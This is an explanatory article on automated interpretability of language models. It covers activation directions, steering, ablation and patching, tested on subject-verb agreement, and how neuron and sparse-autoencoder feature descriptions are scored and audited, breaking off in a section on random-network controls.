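# Automated interpretability of directions and patching: how hypotheses about a model's internals are tested

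## Activations, directions and patching

Automated interpretability uses software, usually other language models, to explain what happens inside a neural network and to check those explanations. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The first automated methods produced descriptions of single neurons. Much current research instead involves claims that a certain direction in the network's internal space represents a concept, or that copying internal values from one run into another changes the output for a stated reason. These claims are harder to state exactly than claims about single neurons, and easier to get wrong, but the arithmetic behind them is simple.

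### Inside a language model

A language model takes a text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. An activation is one of these lists, taken at one layer and one token position, on one input. In Pythia-1b, a small open model that researchers often study, there are 16 layers and each activation has 2,048 numbers. The subject model is the model whose internals someone wants to explain.

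The vector for a token starts as an entry in a lookup table, and each layer adds to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this step as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾. The running sum r is called the residual stream. The output of the layer's attention block, a, brings in information from other tokens, and m is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, compare the residual streams to parallel rivers, one per token, and point out that information can cross between them only through attention. So if a verb comes several words after its noun, some attention head (one of the units that make up an attention block) has to bring the noun's grammatical number to the position where the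 model predicts the verb.

### Why researchers look at directions

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation. Most neurons don't have a single meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov recall an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

This happens for two different reasons. One is that features need not line up with the coordinate axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons and two features, where a feature is some property of the input. When each feature lies on its own axis, each neuron has a single meaning. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the network loses no information. Nothing in the residual stream holds a feature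 to an axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to the residual stream's vectors, undo it in the weights that read them, and get an identical model with different coordinates.

The other reason is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. This is possible because, though a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, it has room for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours, but this interference does little harm when few features are present at once. In one of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features shared two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon when each feature was absent 90% of the time.

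Researchers therefore study directions, which are unit vectors that can point any way in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is roughly a sum of such vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. Some features seem not to fit this hypothesis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) cites features that networks encode in a vector's length, regardless of its direction. Neurons can still be useful. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons inside the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, where the architecture favours the axes, reproduced the model's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. A neuron is a direction that lies along an axis, so a good test for directions also covers neurons.

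Candidate directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large collection of the subject model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds up the results, and training shrinks the gap between that sum and the original activation. Each learned direction is called an SAE feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the features are meaningful, and it has no unique solution. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts and ranked the features by how much damage removing them did. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run. They traced this to a single dominant direction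 in the activations, and when they removed it before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top features recurred in the affected models. Across all features, though, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so an SAE feature is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

### Operations on a direction

In a two-dimensional example, let the activation be h = (2, 1) and the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of h on d is the dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and it measures how strongly the direction is present in the activation.

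Steering adds a multiple of d while the model runs. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that when a direction that tracked the size of a number was added at the best layers, the model gave a larger answer than before in 73% of cases. Ablation removes the direction by setting the projection to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching sets the projection to its value on another input, called the source input. The input being run is called the base input. Suppose the source activation is s = (1, −2), whose projection on d is −1.

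| Operation | Formula | New activation | New projection on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Steering, strength 3 | h + 3d | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Ablation to zero | h − (h·d)d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Patching along d | h + (s·d − h·d)d | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |
| Whole-state patching | s | (1, −2) | −1 |

The last two rows give the same projection but different activations. Patching along d leaves the part of the activation at right angles to d as it was on the base input. Whole-state patching copies the entire vector, including whatever else in it distinguishes the two inputs. Patching has an advantage over steering because the new projection is one the model produced on some input, whereas a steering strength is the experimenter's guess. However, the model may never produce the combination (0.2, −1.4) by itself.

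### A hypothesis about plurals

English subject-verb agreement makes a good test case because the right answer is always clear. After "The keys near the cabinet", the model must choose "are" over "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The running hypothesis is that direction d, at the subject token in a middle layer, encodes whether the subject is plural.

One patch can test the hypothesis, with "The keys near the cabinet" as the base input and "The key near the cabinet" as the source. The researcher runs the source sentence and records the activation at "key" in one layer, such as layer 8. They then run the base sentence up to layer 8, replace the projection on d at "keys" with the one from "key", and run the remaining layers. Any later attention head that reads the subject's number along d now reads a singular. If the hypothesis is right, the model should give "is" a higher probability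 than "are" after "cabinet", even though the input still contains "keys".

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment on Pythia-1b, with pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They measured the log ratio of the probability of the base sentence's verb to that of the source sentence's verb. Without a patch, this averaged 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct verb. Patching a single direction in the output of one late attention head lowered it to −1.50, or odds of about 4.5 to 1 for the other verb. That drop is 71% of the change produced by swapping the subject itself. Patching the other 255 dimensions of the head's output gave 3.71.

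That is strong evidence for a one-dimensional number signal at the last token, though not at the subject. Yao and colleagues also found that one dimension was enough in the residual stream. That dimension appeared to change from layer to layer as the MLPs added more information about number, so a claim about d has to specify the layer.

Whole-state patching would have been much less informative here. Mueller and colleagues observe that replacing a full layer's activations with those from another input gives the same output as running the other input. Replacing only the activations at the subject token can show that number information passes through that position, but not which direction carries it.

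### Four claims in one sentence

The word "carries" in the hypothesis combines four claims: that d responds to plurals, that the model uses d, that d represents nothing else, and that all this holds on some stated range of inputs. Shi and colleagues divide such claims more finely into six levels, from a feature's presence in the activations to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. They warn that success at one level does not establish success at the next.

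Encoding is the easiest claim to check because it needs no intervention. Researchers project activations for many singular and plural subjects onto d and check whether the two groups overlap. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this for SAE features with Cliff's delta, a statistic that equals 1 when every value in one group exceeds every value in the other and 0 when neither group tends to be higher. They kept features with values above 0.7 or below −0.7. In Pythia-70m, more features marked plural nouns than had any effect on the verb.

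Showing that a direction has a causal role requires an intervention. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, worked with BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They found an eight-dimensional subspace that separated singular from plural subjects and pushed the activations to its opposite side. When they did this at every token position in layer 8, BERT's accuracy at choosing the correct verb form fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. When they altered only the subject token, accuracy fell to 57.5%, not far above chance. Some of their sentences contained a second cue to the subject's number, as in "The author that admires the teachers", where "admires" is also singular. In sentences without such a cue, altering the subject token alone brought accuracy close to zero in the early and middle layers. The running hypothesis names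 the subject token, so it may hold only where no other word indicates the subject's number.

A changed output does not show that the model normally uses the direction. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it on the last token of sentences such as "The dog that the woman sees". Judged by steering alone, it would have passed as the plural-verb feature. But in unaltered runs its value depended on whether "woman" was singular or plural, and not on "dog", so the model was not using it for agreement with the main subject. They concluded that a candidate must also take clearly separate values in ordinary runs, high where the hypothesis applies and low where it does not.

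Specificity is the claim that d carries nothing besides number. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as Pr(z | ℓ + αd) = Pr(z | ℓ), with d replacing the paper's symbol for the direction. This means that moving the activation ℓ along d by any amount α should not change the probability of any other attribute z. Researchers can check only some of these attributes. Hao and Linzen applied their intervention to words that are neither nouns nor verbs and found no harm to BERT's predictions of them. The same intervention along a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average. SAE features can be less specific. One of the plural features in Pythia-70m responded mostly to people ("men", "children"), and another to words from art and religion. The choice of test words can also hide a lack of specificity.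 A direction that changes the probability of "is" relative to "are" may relate to the progressive tense, so Solinsky and Pakhomov scored their patches on 367 verb pairs.

Scope is the part of a hypothesis that papers most easily leave vague. Yao and colleagues found their mechanism, 18 neurons and one attention head, on sentences with a prepositional phrase. Patching it still produced 82% of the full change on sentences from Wikipedia, but the mechanism failed on templates with an added adverb. The scope also includes the direction of the patch. With the strongest noun feature in Pythia-70m, on sentences with a relative clause, patching the singular value into a plural sentence moved the verb preference 64% of the way, while the reverse patch moved it 21%. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a sign that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. In Llama-3.1-8b, the leading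 feature showed the opposite pattern, with 46% for singular into plural and 69% for the reverse. A patch from "key" into "keys" could therefore succeed where the reverse patch fails, and reporting only one would mislead.

### Too many directions to check by hand

A researcher with a hunch can gather all this evidence for one direction, but there are too many candidates to test them all this way. Neurons form a finite list, whereas Mueller and colleagues note that the possible directions are infinite, so no search can cover them all. An SAE reduces them to a finite list, but one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. A person working full time would need about 280 years to spend one minute on each feature, and testing a four-part claim takes much longer than a minute.

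Filters that take little compute are of limited help. A common one uses gradients to estimate the effect of a large change from that of a tiny one. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that it missed important features in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, and they ended up computing the patching effect of every feature in the two dictionaries, 16,384 in one and 32,768 in the other. They did this for a single grammatical property, chosen in advance, at the input end of each model. When nobody knows beforehand what a direction represents, someone also has to come up with the description.

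This is why researchers use programs both to describe directions and to test the descriptions, as they had already done for single neurons. People will never check most of the results, so thousands of false descriptions will pass if the test is flawed.

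## How explanations of single neurons are written and scored

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, May 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then helped to score its own explanations. Much of the later work on directions reuses parts of this method and shares its weaknesses.

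### Explain, simulate, compare

The first step is to find text that activates the neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how researchers ran 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 that activated each neuron most. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), they gave the explainer, GPT-4, five of these excerpts. Each excerpt was marked with the neuron's activation on every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short phrase such as "days of the week" to explain the neuron.

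In the second step, GPT-4 served as the simulator. It received the explanation and a new excerpt, without the activations, and predicted a value from 0 to 10 for each token. The prediction can be an average of the possible values, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. For example, if it gives 10 a probability of 30% and 0 a probability of 70%, the predicted activation is 3.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula that OpenAI's code uses, with sums over every token of every excerpt:

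r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

An explanation's score depends heavily on the test excerpts. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activation to predict. Many neurons are also polysemantic, and no short phrase can cover all their meanings. For these reasons, the team also reported a "top-and-random" score, which uses five excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones.

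### Scores for 307,200 neurons

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons and announced that "over 1,000" of them had explanations with a score of at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the release and counted about 1,700, which is consistent with OpenAI's lower bound and is about 0.6% of the total. Most explanations scored poorly. In a sample of 400 neurons, Chen found a mean score of 0.160.

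Scores were lower in later layers and dropped steeply for larger subject models. Scores rose only slowly as the explainer got stronger, and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. It helped to have GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. An explanation might predict activations through some code that only a language model could read, so the team checked whether people preferred the explanations with higher scores, and people did.

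Explanations with a low average score can still carry information about their neurons. Chen gave the same 400 explanations to another simulator, a commercial model called Jev, and the average score was 0.197. When Chen shuffled the explanations among the neurons, the average fell to 0.017.

However, a simulator can get much of a top-and-random score without identifying which tokens matter. The released files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Chen found that predicting "active" for every token in those five excerpts and "inactive" everywhere else scores 0.227, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. A predictor given only each excerpt's average activation scores 0.288. Chen chose the first rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the excerpts, so the order can't explain its score. Still, a modest top-and-random score may reflect only the ability to tell active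 excerpts from inactive ones.

### Scoring by effect on the output

Correlation measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, and ignores what the neuron does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues had a second measure for this, called ablation scoring. The experimenter runs GPT-2 XL three times on the same text. The first run is normal, the second uses the simulator's predictions in place of the neuron's activations, and the third uses the neuron's mean activation. The score is

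1 − (change in output with the predictions) / (change in output with the mean)

The change in output is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over tokens and texts. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the mean score 0. If using the mean changes the output by 0.010 and using the predictions changes it by 0.008, the score is 0.2. The scale of the predictions affects the score, so the experimenter must first fit them to the neuron's usual range.

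Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. The OpenAI team mostly used correlation scoring, which they found was a reasonable proxy for it. But the two scores can differ greatly in size. According to Oikarinen and Weng, most of the GPT-2 XL explanations had ablation scores very close to 0 on random excerpts.

Oikarinen and Weng scored explanations of neurons in image classifiers by both correlation and ablation, and found a quadratic relation between the two scores. In the classifier ResNet-50, their best method averaged 0.38 on correlation and 0.07 on ablation. This relation would make sense if the damage to the output grows with the squared error, because predictions with a correlation of r account for r² of the variance in the activations, which is less than 3% for a correlation of 0.16.

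Part of the problem may be that explainers see only the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng removed the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The proportions may differ in language models, but there too an explainer that sees only the top excerpts would miss anything a neuron responds to only at lower activations.

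### Searching for directions that score well

Bills and colleagues also tried their method on directions. They started with a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations as if it were a neuron. Then they held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them. This correlation changes smoothly as the direction turns, so its gradient shows which way to turn it. They repeated the cycle by having GPT-4 explain the new direction. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons.

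This was early evidence that directions can be easier to explain than neurons. But the comparison favours the directions, because they were chosen to maximise the score and the neurons were not. With the predictions fixed, finding the best direction is close to linear regression. A direction in GPT-2 XL has more than a thousand numbers to adjust, while ten short excerpts contain only a few hundred tokens, so some direction will fit almost any list of predictions perfectly. The score is therefore informative only on excerpts not used in the search. A high score on those excerpts is evidence that the direction encodes something, but not that the model uses it.

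### An audit of the best explanations

To check the highest-scoring explanations, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the explanation and on no others.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the explanation. They checked the results by hand, found that over 95% of the sentences were valid, and left out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

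Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as the prediction and the neuron's activation as the truth. Precision is therefore the share of strings fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of strings activating the neuron that fit the explanation. Someone who treats the neuron as a detector of a concept would swap the two names. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "days of the week", and the neuron activates on 12 of the 20 test strings that name days of the week and on 12 other strings. The explanation's precision is 12/20, or 0.6, and its recall is 12/24, or 0.5.

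The real averages were close to this, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The mean F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the explanations did contain information about their neurons. But about a third of the strings that fit an explanation left its neuron inactive, and half of the strings that activated the neuron didn't fit the explanation.

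The original score did not show which explanations were better, since its correlation with F1 was about −0.1. This is limited evidence against the score, because all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a good score might correlate weakly with F1 over such a narrow range. The threshold at zero may also make the explanations look worse, because it counts a barely positive activation as much as a strong one.

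Many of the errors had a pattern. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated mostly on days that came after the word "on", but also on "Google" and "Facebook" in the same position. Another, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", activated about as strongly on "major" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues found that neurons responded to antonyms in this way for at least 6 of 100 explanations they inspected. More often, the neuron responded to a second concept unrelated to the explanation, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

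### Why the score misses false positives

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a faulty explanation gets a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts the neuron's activations on them. If none of them also contains "2001", the mistake can show up only if one of the five random excerpts does. If 0.1% of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. In the audit, its precision would be 0.5, because half of the test sentences would contain "2001".

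Even when "2001" appears, the score drops only slightly. If each excerpt has 64 tokens, each top excerpt contains "2000" once, and one random excerpt contains "2001" once, the simulator predicts six equal activations, of which five are real. The correlation over all 640 tokens is 0.91, still well above 0.8.

Random excerpts are just as unlikely to reveal a meaning that the explanation leaves out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine an SAE feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but to only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. If the top excerpts all happen to mention Socrates, the explanation "Socrates" will score well even though it leaves out Los Angeles.

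### Swapping a neuron's value between inputs

In the other half of the audit, Huang and colleagues used patching, which they call an interchange intervention, to test whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. One example is the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is 2023 in the base input and 2000 in the source input. GPT-2 XL should complete these with 2024 and 2001. The experimenter then runs the base input again, but sets the neuron to the value it had on the source input. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

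A concept such as "number" probably involves many neurons, so Huang and colleagues patched groups of them. They chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that cover the explanations of about 80,000 neurons. They devised two tasks for each concept, with 256 pairs of inputs per task. For plurals, one task was to continue "We saw the trees, which" with "were". The researchers made three rankings of the neurons, one by the scores of the relevant GPT-4 explanations, one by how selectively the neurons activated on the relevant words, and one at random. They then patched the top 1% of each ranking, the top 6%, and so on up to 100%.

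On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had about as much effect as random ones. They had more effect than random neurons only for numbers, and even then much less than the neurons ranked highest by activation. The activation ranking had the advantage of using the test inputs, but its success means that neurons with larger effects existed. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activation, which is still hundreds of neurons, produced 80% of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's answer.

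These results are a good reason not to rely on the explanations when deciding which neurons to edit. But OpenAI intended the explanations only to describe the text that activates a neuron, and the results don't refute them as descriptions of that text. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron that activates on periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or might be counting sentences. A neuron could also carry the year and still fail the test if hundreds of other neurons still carried the base input's year.

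### From neurons to directions

Simulation scoring needs only one number per token, which a projection onto a direction provides, so researchers adopted it for SAE features. They later added detection and fuzzing, yes-or-no tests that take less compute. As with neurons, the scores are sensitive to the choice of excerpts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the corpus and the sample of examples affected the scores of SAE features more than the SAE's design did.

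The audit's tests also apply to a direction d. Instead of doing an interchange intervention on a neuron, the researcher patches along d. To test the precision and recall of the claim that d activates on plurals, the researcher must first choose a threshold for activation, because a projection on an arbitrary direction can be positive or negative on any input and has no natural value for "inactive".

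Huang and colleagues doubted that single neurons are the right unit of analysis, which is a reason to study directions instead. But they also trained linear probes to predict whether a string fits an explanation, using a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, which is a projection on a direction, up to scale. F1 reached 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. A direction that predicts a concept is therefore easy to find even among neurons with no special connection to it, so finding one is weak evidence that the model represents the concept there.

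Huang and colleagues also doubted that natural language is a good medium for explanations, and the same problem applies to directions. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL explanations contain the words "related to". An explanation such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. They suggested that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. That is practical for spelling patterns, which they already checked with short programs, but much harder for most concepts. Even "plural subject" in the running hypothesis leaves open whether "scissors", "the team" or "Alice and Bob" should count. Whoever writes the test sentences has to decide, and the score depends on their decision.

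## Scoring a description of a direction

If a direction is correctly described as "plural subject", it should be strongly present in text with plural subjects and weak elsewhere, and amplifying it should make the model write as though the subject were plural. Researchers have automated tests for both predictions, most of them developed for SAE features. These features are exactly zero on most tokens, so text divides cleanly into active and inactive tokens.

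### Detection and fuzzing

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced simulation's token-by-token predictions with yes-or-no questions about short excerpts. Their open-source library, Delphi, runs the subject model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each SAE feature is active. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of the feature.

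In detection, a language model called the scorer receives the description and five shuffled excerpts, and labels each excerpt 1 if it fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts per feature where the feature was inactive and 100 where it was active, with ten of the active ones from each decile of activation strength. The score is the share of correct labels, so guessing gives about 0.5.

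Fuzzing works the same way, except that every excerpt has some tokens marked and the scorer decides whether the marks are in the right place. Under the plural hypothesis, "The keys near the cabinet" is marked correctly if the mark is on "keys" and incorrectly if it is on "near".

The table compares the prices of these tests and of simulation at 100 excerpts per feature, and gives the rank correlations between their scores on 800 descriptions. The last column uses people's ratings of how well 81 descriptions matched the text.

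| Test | Cost per 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 | $31,500 | – | 0.60 |

The simulation prices assume a shortcut that needs the simulator's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt. Providers of the best closed models don't offer these probabilities. Without the shortcut, simulation costs $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude. Scoring all 34 million features of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE by detection would cost about $200,000 at the Llama price.

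Fuzzing agrees with simulation better than detection does because fuzzing and simulation both depend on which tokens are active, whereas detection depends only on which excerpts are. One feature's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb. But it scored 0.43 on detection, because so many sentences contain such a verb that the description didn't help pick out the active excerpts. The description of a feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the simulator to predict the part of the address where the feature was active. A description that does well on only one test has usually captured only part of the pattern, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using several tests.

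Descriptions typically get moderate scores. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both.

### Weak activations and near misses

Most activations are weak, which matters because these scores depend on the choice of excerpts. In a study of Delphi's failures on an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported that over 98% of activations fell in the lower quantiles, where the text looked much noisier than at the top.

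A description based on the top excerpts can be too narrow. For one feature in the study by Paulo and colleagues, the top excerpts were all about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, and a description of that concept scored 0.74 on detection. When the explainer was given excerpts from the whole range of activations, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy to the description, and the score rose to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample hid the pattern. The top excerpts led to a description about food that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague phrase about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. On average the wider sample helped a little, raising the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on the top excerpts alone would not have revealed this.

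The choice of inactive excerpts can matter even more. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, illustrated the problem with a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Suppose "stop" appears without either of those words before it once in 10,000 tokens. A hundred random inactive excerpts contain 3,200 tokens, so the chance that any of them includes "stop" is only about 27%. Even if one does, the scorer makes one mistake across the 200 active and inactive excerpts, and the detection score is 99.5%. If all 100 inactive excerpts contained "stop", the same description would score 50%.

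A near-miss negative for the running hypothesis is "The key near the cabinets", which has a plural noun that isn't the subject. Near misses are harder to find for a feature nobody has studied. EleutherAI tried taking them from text that activates neighbouring features, whose directions have a high cosine similarity with the one being tested. But two neighbours can be active on the same excerpt, in which case it isn't a negative, and the group put the results in an appendix. Paulo and colleagues still used random negatives in their main results, though they cite work showing that a significant fraction of descriptions can't distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

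Fuzzing has a similar problem. In EleutherAI's first experiments, the wrong marks were on randomly chosen inactive tokens, and the scorer almost never recognised them as wrong. It did well on the correctly marked excerpts, which made up 50 of the 70 in each test, so a respectable average score could hide the failure.

### Metrics that tolerate vague descriptions

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this concern into two sanity checks, which apply to any unit whose activation is a single number, including a direction. Both tests start with a description known to be right and labels that show which inputs fit it. The missing-labels test deletes about half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds about as many false positive labels as there are true ones, to imitate a description that is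 too general. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

In one example, a neuron that is active on pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has a recall of 1, since it covers all three pictures that activate the neuron, but a precision of 0.5, since it also covers the three that don't. "Dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. To score "pet" above both, a metric has to combine precision and recall, as F1 and intersection over union do (the latter is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do either).

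Of 18 metrics, five passed both tests: F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and Pearson correlation on uniformly sampled inputs. Pearson correlation failed with top-and-random sampling, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons, because it dropped for only 60% of real neurons when the description became too general. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs, dropped for 54%.

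The result for balanced accuracy applies to detection, because a test with equal numbers of active and random inactive excerpts measures balanced accuracy, whatever the true proportions in the corpus. In the "stop" example, half of the occurrences that fit the description are inactive, so the description has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, yet it scores at least 99.5% on detection in nearly every test. A researcher could in principle recover the F1 by weighting the mistakes by how common inactive text is, but for rare features this requires many thousands of inactive excerpts.

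How much this matters depends on which descriptions are being compared. Oikarinen and colleagues also took neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and checked whether each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, close to F1's 0.81. So detection can probably distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one, but it is weakest when the alternative is a slightly broader version of the correct one.

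### When similar text leaves a feature inactive

A description can also fit every active excerpt and still be too broad. If a feature is active on some requests for harmful information, its top excerpts may all look like harmful requests, without showing that the feature stays at zero on many others. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using a description. They collected 15 active excerpts for a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

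They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 that had failed to activate the intended features, mixed with real active excerpts and texts for unrelated features. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the failures came from the features rather than the texts. However, 82 out of 1,347 is only 6%, and the sample was favourable because Tian and colleagues had excluded rare features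 and those that stopped activating when they shortened the excerpts, which left 2,061 of an initial 10,000.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. One known cause is feature absorption. For example, a mathematics feature may stay at zero on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature and its training favours using few features at once. This is a fault in the SAE's encoder, so the subject model's activation may still have a large projection on the mathematics direction. Repeating the test with the plain projection is therefore worthwhile before rejecting a description of a direction.

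### Controls with random networks

A high score might come from the text and the method rather than from anything the subject model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced a model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on its activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 features per SAE. They repeated this with the weights saved before training began. As a negative control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that a token never had the same vector twice.

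Fuzzing was measured by AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, and only the noise control was near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

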